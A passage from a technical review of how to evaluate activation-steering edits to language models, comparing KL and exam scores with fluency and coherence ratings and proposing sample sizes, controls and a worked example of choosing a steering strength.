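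Some weak edits raised exam accuracy. In a test on the smaller model, Yang and colleagues reversed the direction of the edit, and the gain disappeared or became a loss, so it probably depended on the concept. A higher exam score after steering is therefore not evidence that the model writes better.

Fluency and relevance often disagreed within the generation tests. The losses below are on a scale from 0 to 2 and come from English prompts, with each method at its chosen strength.

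| Method | Fluency, smaller model | Relevance, smaller model | Fluency, larger model | Relevance, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Token-by-token strength, all layers | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Difference of averages | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Trained vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| LoRA | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

On the larger model, the trained vector reduced relevance four times as much as it reduced fluency, so a test of fluency alone would miss most of the harm. LoRA is only an analogy for steering, because it changes the model's weights instead of its activations, but its text also lost more relevance than fluency. This suggests that the pattern is not limited to activation edits. Some loss of relevance may be unavoidable with any method, because including an unrelated concept in an answer leaves less room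 to address the question.

### Accuracy and coherence in the same answers

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation between exam accuracy and coherence. Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer, Goodfire's tool for turning a request such as "be funny" into an edit of sparse-autoencoder features. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B answered 171 MMLU questions under 14 such requests. Unlike in Yang and colleagues' study, the models reasoned in writing before answering. GPT-4o-mini rated each response for coherence from 1 to 5, using a rubric that covers language, organisation and fit to the task.

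| Condition | 8B accuracy | 8B coherence | 70B accuracy | 70B coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 64% | 4.6 | 86% | 4.9 |
| Request in the prompt | 66% | 4.6 | 87% | 4.9 |
| Auto Steer | 46% | 2.2 | 73% | 3.9 |
| Prompt and Auto Steer | 53% | 2.5 | 79% | 4.4 |

Across individual responses, the correlation between coherence and accuracy was 0.302 for the 8B model and 0.307 for the 70B model. Accuracy was 30% to 35% for responses with a coherence near 1 and 70% to 90% for those with a coherence of 5. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that steering disrupts the reasoning as well as the surface of the text.

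The correlation can't show whether fixed-answer tests agree with generation tests, because both scores come from the same generated response. If a model starts repeating itself halfway through its reasoning, it may never reach an answer. Sprejer and colleagues counted responses without a properly marked answer as wrong, and found that most of these were incoherent. The model may still have been able to answer correctly. Difficult questions could also explain some of the correlation, since they can produce both muddled reasoning and wrong answers without any steering.

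The two scores also did not always fall together. On the 8B model, steering towards humour gave a coherence of 1.4 and an accuracy of 32%. Steering towards an educational style gave a slightly higher coherence, 1.7, but a lower accuracy, 25%, which is no better than guessing among four options.

Hao and colleagues' results are closer to a real disagreement. Their coherence ratings and MMLU scores supported opposite conclusions about whether larger models withstand steering better.

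### Damage that appears only in generation

No numerical result from these studies shows an edit that kept a normal fixed-text score but produced text that people or an LLM judge rated as clearly damaged. The closest case is Rodríguez and colleagues' comparison of two methods on Gemma2-2B, where the method that raised Wikipedia perplexity less had an output perplexity about 13% higher than the other's.

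A 13% gap in output perplexity could reflect an unusual style or topic, so it doesn't establish that the text was worse. The invented loop example shows that this outcome is possible in principle, but demonstrating it on a real model would require ratings of the text as well as a fixed-text score.

### What else could explain a disagreement?

Accumulating errors are only one possible reason an edit passes one test and fails the other, because the two tests usually differ in several ways.

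Exam questions and open-ended instructions may respond differently to the same edit. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of the prompt's language by giving the same instructions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish while keeping the edit and its strength fixed. Relative to the unsteered model in the same language, difference-of-averages steering on the smaller model reduced fluency by 0.26 in English and by an average of 0.58 in the other four languages. Fluency fell more in the other languages for 9 of the 13 methods that had a substantial steering effect on this model. An edit could therefore leave the English MMLU score normal but damage Korean text, even if errors did not accumulate during generation.

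**Decoding.** Yang and colleagues computed exam scores without sampling, but they sampled the text for the fluency ratings at a temperature of 1.0, which can produce unlikely words. Entesari and colleagues computed KL over the whole vocabulary but apparently generated text with top-p sampling. Some of AISP's large KL could therefore come from tokens that the sampler always excluded, which would help explain why its responses looked normal.

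SteerScope scores MMLU from one prediction, fluency from up to 128 generated tokens, and MATH from up to 1,024. At the earlier example's loop probability of 0.005 per token, 47% of samples would have looped after 128 tokens and over 99% after 1,024. A model that could still solve the problems might then fail nearly all that needed long answers, while about half of its short texts contained no loop. In a comparison of MATH with MMLU, this would look like a loss of mathematical ability.

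Stickland and colleagues also tried steering only when a separate program, Llama Guard 2, classified a request as unsafe. It classified every MT-Bench question as safe, so no answers were steered. The good score shows that the filter left ordinary questions alone, but doesn't measure how well the model writes when steered. A classifier that takes less compute wrongly flagged 20% of the questions. If the answers to those questions lost as much as steered answers do on average, the loss at −0.75 would shrink from 1.86 points to about 0.4.

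To isolate accumulation, an experiment must change only the source of the prefix and keep the edit and task the same. McKenzie and colleagues came close to this when they found that the steered model stayed on topic better if it continued a passage from the unsteered model. This is good evidence that the steered model's own text made it drift further, although the on-topic passage may also have made the task easier by showing how an answer should begin.

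## How should an edit be tested so that neither kind of score hides damage?

Two tests of an edit may disagree because of the edit or because the tests differ. Running both tests on the same set of responses removes most of the second cause. The unsteered and edited models first respond to the same prompts. Both models then score all the responses under teacher forcing, and judges and people rate the same responses.

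### One set-up for both tests

The evaluator first fixes the prompts, the decoding rule and the token positions where the edit applies. The prompts should resemble those expected in the intended use and be in the same language.

Studies differ in which tokens they edit. Herbster and colleagues allow for steering either all tokens or only the generated ones. Whichever the evaluator chooses, the fixed-text test has to edit the same positions. Two checks catch most mistakes:

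- At a strength of 0, the KL divergence should be zero at every token.
- When the edited model scores an answer it wrote earlier, it should assign each token the same probability as when it wrote it, apart from rounding. (Both probabilities must come from before temperature and top-p.)

If the second check fails, the edit is probably off, or in the wrong place, during one of the tests.

### Why one strength is not enough

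In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) steered three models that generate both text and images. They made vectors for concepts such as happy versus sad and tested five strengths in each direction. They set each range so that the largest one or two strengths broke the output. Gemini 3.7 Flash rated the fluency of each text from 0 to 2 without seeing the prompt or the strength.

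The steering effect on text peaked at 0.4 of the range, where fluency had already fallen to about three quarters of the unsteered level. Beyond that point, fluency collapsed. At 0.6 of the range, image coherence was still about 90% of the unsteered level, and the steering effect on images had reached over 90% of its maximum.

A test at strength 0.4 alone would have shown a moderate loss of fluency but missed the collapse, while a test only at a much higher strength would have made the vectors look useless for text. The steering score could also have missed the collapse, because Zeng and colleagues told the judge scoring the concept to ignore quality, so repetitive text could still count as a success.

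The 0.4 figure doesn't apply to other edits because it depends on where the range ends. For text, it corresponds to a strength of 40 in one of the three models and 10 in the other two. The tested strengths were a fifth of the range apart, so the results don't show exactly where the collapse began. An evaluator who finds a good setting next to a bad one should test more strengths between them.

Each vector needs its own strength sweep. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering one behaviour affects 66 others. They initially ran 26 vectors on Gemma-3-4B at the same strength, 0.02. A later sweep found that the highest strength at which the output stayed coherent was 0.008 for three of the vectors, so they had run at 2.5 times their limit. Ong and colleagues kept the three in their results and disclosed the problem. On Gemma-3-12B,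 they found no usable strength for one behaviour.

### Measuring KL on both models' answers

The evaluator next computes the average per-token KL separately on the unsteered model's answers and on the edited model's answers, and states the direction of the KL. Either average alone can miss a loop, as in the earlier example.

Averaging KL over blocks of, say, 100 tokens shows whether the models' predictions differ more as an answer gets longer. The evaluator should also record the 99th percentile and the maximum for each answer, because an average can hide a few large changes. A 99th percentile taken over the tokens of all answers together could miss an answer that goes wrong from start to finish. If this happens to one answer in 150, and all the answers are equally long, that answer supplies only 0.67% of the tokens, so all of them could lie in the top 1%, above the percentile.

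None of these figures should be used to decide whether an edit passes. Entesari and colleagues' edits had a large KL and still produced responses that scored well. KL is more useful for choosing which answers to read, starting with those that have the highest peaks.

### How long should the samples be?

Samples should be as long as the answers in actual use, since a loop that begins at token 300 can't appear in a 100-token sample. If people will hold conversations with the model, the test should include conversations too. Herbster and colleagues chose their settings on single answers, where uniform steering towards compassion kept at least 90% of the well-behaved model's coherence. At the same setting, coherence declined over the course of ten-turn conversations. With their two selective methods, the model stayed coherent throughout.

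### How many samples?

Suppose each answer collapses with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that none of n answers collapses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 150 answers collapses, the 95% upper limit on the true collapse rate is 1.98%. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no collapses would be below 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of answers gives nearly the same limit.

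| Answers, none collapsed | 95% upper limit on the collapse rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

One collapse in 150 answers raises the limit to 3.1%, two raise it to 4.1%, and three to 5.1%.

The calculation requires independent answers, and several answers to one prompt are usually not independent. If the evaluator draws m answers per prompt and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is roughly

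n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 30 prompts, five answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same prompt, the 150 answers count as about 50 independent answers, and the upper limit rises to 5.8%. Under greedy decoding, all five answers to a prompt are the same, so 150 independent answers require 150 prompts.

### What a mean rating hides

Suppose the unsteered model averages 95 out of 100 for coherence. An edit makes 5% of answers collapse to a score of 5 and leaves the rest at 95. The new mean is

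0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 5 = 90.5

One user in twenty gets gibberish, but the average score is still 95% of the baseline, as it would be if every answer had become slightly worse. Under a rule that requires 90% of the baseline, this edit would pass until more than 10.5% of its answers were gibberish.

The evaluator should therefore report how many answers score below a threshold such as 50 and compare that number with the unsteered model's, because low scores also occur without steering. In Robertson and colleagues' prompting experiment, the answers meant to sound professional had the highest average coherence of any trait, but the lowest of them scored 15. The lowest score for hallucination was 1.

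### Screening, judging and reading

A program first flags answers that are empty, hit the token limit, or loop. It should check for loops both in the whole answer and in its ending alone. Flagged answers stay in the sample, since removing them would hide the damage.

An LLM judge then rates every answer in random order, with the condition labels hidden. If most scores are near the top of the scale, the judge can compare answers in pairs. Herbster and colleagues ran a tournament of these comparisons among five steering strengths and two unsteered baselines, and the results supported the ranking of strengths from the separate scores.

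People should read the suspect answers (those with flags, low scores, high KL peaks or unusual perplexity) and a random sample of the rest, which can reveal faults that no automatic check detected. They should see steered and unsteered answers mixed together, along with any source document that an answer is supposed to follow.

The suspect answers and the random draw need different weights. Suppose people read all 20 suspect answers out of 150, plus 30 drawn at random from the other 130, and find two faulty answers among the suspects and one in the random draw. The one in the random draw represents 130/30, or about 4.3, faulty answers, so the estimate for the whole set is 6.3 faulty answers, or 4.2%. Dividing three by 50 would give 6%, which is too high because suspects make up a larger share of the answers read than of the whole set.

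### Three controls

The unsteered model's answers show how often loops, low scores and other faults occur without steering. They need the same screening and rating as the steered model's answers.

The second control is an edit in a random direction, with the same length, layer and token positions as the real edit. If it breaks the text as often as the real edit does, the edit is probably too large in any direction. If only the real edit causes damage, the problem is its direction. This control requires several random vectors, because their effects can differ.

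Published results from random-direction controls vary widely. Ong and colleagues found that random directions changed behaviour ratings by only about 0.007 points on a four-point scale, even at 7.5 times the calibrated strength. The median significant side effect of their real vectors was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Their control used only one random seed and six combinations of conditions, and it measured behaviour, not text quality. In Pletenev's watermark study, by contrast, a random direction raised perplexity by a factor of thousands.

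The third control is a prompt that asks for the same concept. If the prompted and steered answers express the concept about equally strongly, comparing them shows how much of any worsening in the scores comes from the edit rather than from the concept itself, as with the coherence scores earlier.

### Choosing an operating point

Published rules for choosing a setting let different faults through.

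| Source | Rule | What can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Herbster and colleagues | Strongest trait with at least 90% of baseline coherence | Collapse in about one answer in ten |
| Robertson and colleagues | Highest mean of concept and coherence scores | A loss of coherence offset by an equal gain in the concept |
| Ong and colleagues | Widest range of strengths in which every sampled answer passes limits on perplexity and repetition | Fluent answers that are false or off topic |

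The 90% rule also missed a loss of ability. Uniform steering at the settings the rule selected lowered scores on MMLU and on two tests of generated answers, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. Herbster and colleagues' coherence rubric covers only fluency, structure and grammar, so an answer can become less useful without scoring lower on coherence.

Ong and colleagues use a rule to find how far each behaviour can be steered before the text degrades. An answer passes if its perplexity under the unsteered model rises by at most 20% and its ratio of unique content is at least 0.3. They then measure side effects at five strengths within the passing range, with four samples per prompt at each strength. The ranges differ greatly between models, from at most ±0.06 on Gemma-3-4B to as much as ±0.8 on Qwen2.5-7B.

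Requiring every answer to pass prevents good answers from compensating for broken ones, but the rule becomes stricter as the number of samples grows. If 1% of answers fail, a test of 20 answers has an 82% chance of finding no failures, while a test of 300 has only a 5% chance. The limits are also fairly loose. A loop can lower perplexity, and if the unique-content ratio counts different words, three copies of the ferry sentence would score 0.33 and pass.

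A safer rule is to first exclude any setting that collapses more often than the evaluator can accept, then any whose coherence is clearly below that of prompted answers. The evaluator then chooses the remaining setting with the strongest effect.

The evaluator should also test settings close to the chosen one. Herbster and colleagues found that uniform steering towards compassion worked best at layer 29, but that at high strengths coherence fell severely beyond layer 30. A setting this close to a sharp drop may fail when the prompts change slightly. The evaluator should also test the chosen setting on new prompts, because the best score among many settings is often partly luck.

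### An invented edit from start to finish

Suppose a company wants its customer-service model to sound warmer. It makes a warmth vector and adds it to the activations at one layer for every generated token. Answers can be up to 400 tokens long, and customers usually write about five messages. The company collects 150 typical questions and samples one answer to each question at each of five strengths. KL here is KL(P‖Q), averaged per token.

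| Strength | Warmth | Coherence | KL on unsteered answers | KL on edited answers | Collapsed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 94 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 55 | 94 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0 |
| 4 | 70 | 92 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0 |
| 6 | 79 | 89 | 0.036 | 0.045 | 7 |
| 8 | 80 | 69 | 0.064 | 0.078 | 41 |

KL on the unsteered answers grows smoothly with the square of the steering strength, with no abrupt change between strengths 4 and 6, where loops begin.

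The rating rules don't help much either, because a strength of 6 has the highest mean of warmth and coherence, 84, and keeps 95% of baseline coherence. Its observed collapse rate, 7 in 150 or 4.7%, would also pass Pletenev's 5% limit. But the upper limit on its true collapse rate is 8.6%, and the company won't accept a rate above 2%. Random vectors of the same length produce no loops, which suggests that the warmth direction causes the loops.

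At a strength of 8, KL on the edited answers falls from 0.090 in the first 100 tokens to 0.066 in the last 100. By then, 27% of the answers are looping, and the two models predict similar continuations of a loop, so the lower KL does not show that the answers have recovered.

A strength of 4 seems acceptable, with no collapse in 150 answers. The company then runs 150 five-turn conversations. In 12 of them, the edited model's final answer repeats a sentence from an earlier turn, compared with 2 for the unsteered model. That difference is unlikely to be chance, so the company lowers the strength to 3, and the number of conversations with repetition drops to 3.

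On 150 new questions, steering at a strength of 3 scores 63 for warmth and 93 for coherence, and no answers collapse. People check 50 of these answers and 50 from the unsteered model, including the suspect answers from each set, against the company's refund policy. After weighting, they estimate that 3.6% of the steered answers and 4.2% of the unsteered ones contain a fault. With so few faults, the difference means little, but there is no sign that the edit made the answers worse.

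In the last control, the model is unedited and has a prompt that asks for a warm tone. It scores 72 for warmth and 92 for coherence, with repetition in 2 of 150 conversations and no collapse. The edit is safe enough to use at a strength of 3, but the prompt gives more warmth with almost no drawback, so the company uses the prompt instead. It keeps the edit in reserve in case customers get the model to ignore its instructions.

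### A cheaper version for large sweeps

The full procedure takes too much computation to run on hundreds of combinations of layer and strength. Ong and colleagues needed about 128,000 answers per model to measure side effects, and they scored each answer on all 67 behaviours.

The evaluator could start with a smaller round that uses 20 answers per setting, capped at a moderate length, and only the automatic checks for loops and empty output. For 100 settings, this takes 2,000 answers instead of 15,000. The evaluator can also compute KL on one saved set of unsteered answers to measure how much each setting changes the model's predictions. An LLM judge then scores the settings that pass this round, and the best two or three go through the full procedure.

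Twenty answers are enough to catch frequent collapse but not rare collapse. A setting that breaks 20% of answers has a 1% chance of producing 20 intact ones, while a setting that breaks 5% has a 36% chance. The first round also misses late loops, topic drift, false statements and repetition between turns, so it can eliminate bad settings but can't show that a setting is safe.

Searching fewer layers speeds up the search further. Before any steering, Robertson and colleagues rank layers by how consistently the activation differences at the last token of the prompt point in the same direction. Searching only the 15 top-ranked layers reduced the average number of trials needed to come within 5% of a search's best score from 13.7 to 8.2. The best score changed by only 0.16 points on average, but the restriction noticeably hurt steering for 8 of 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8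 points. A faster search still needs a separate check for rare collapse.
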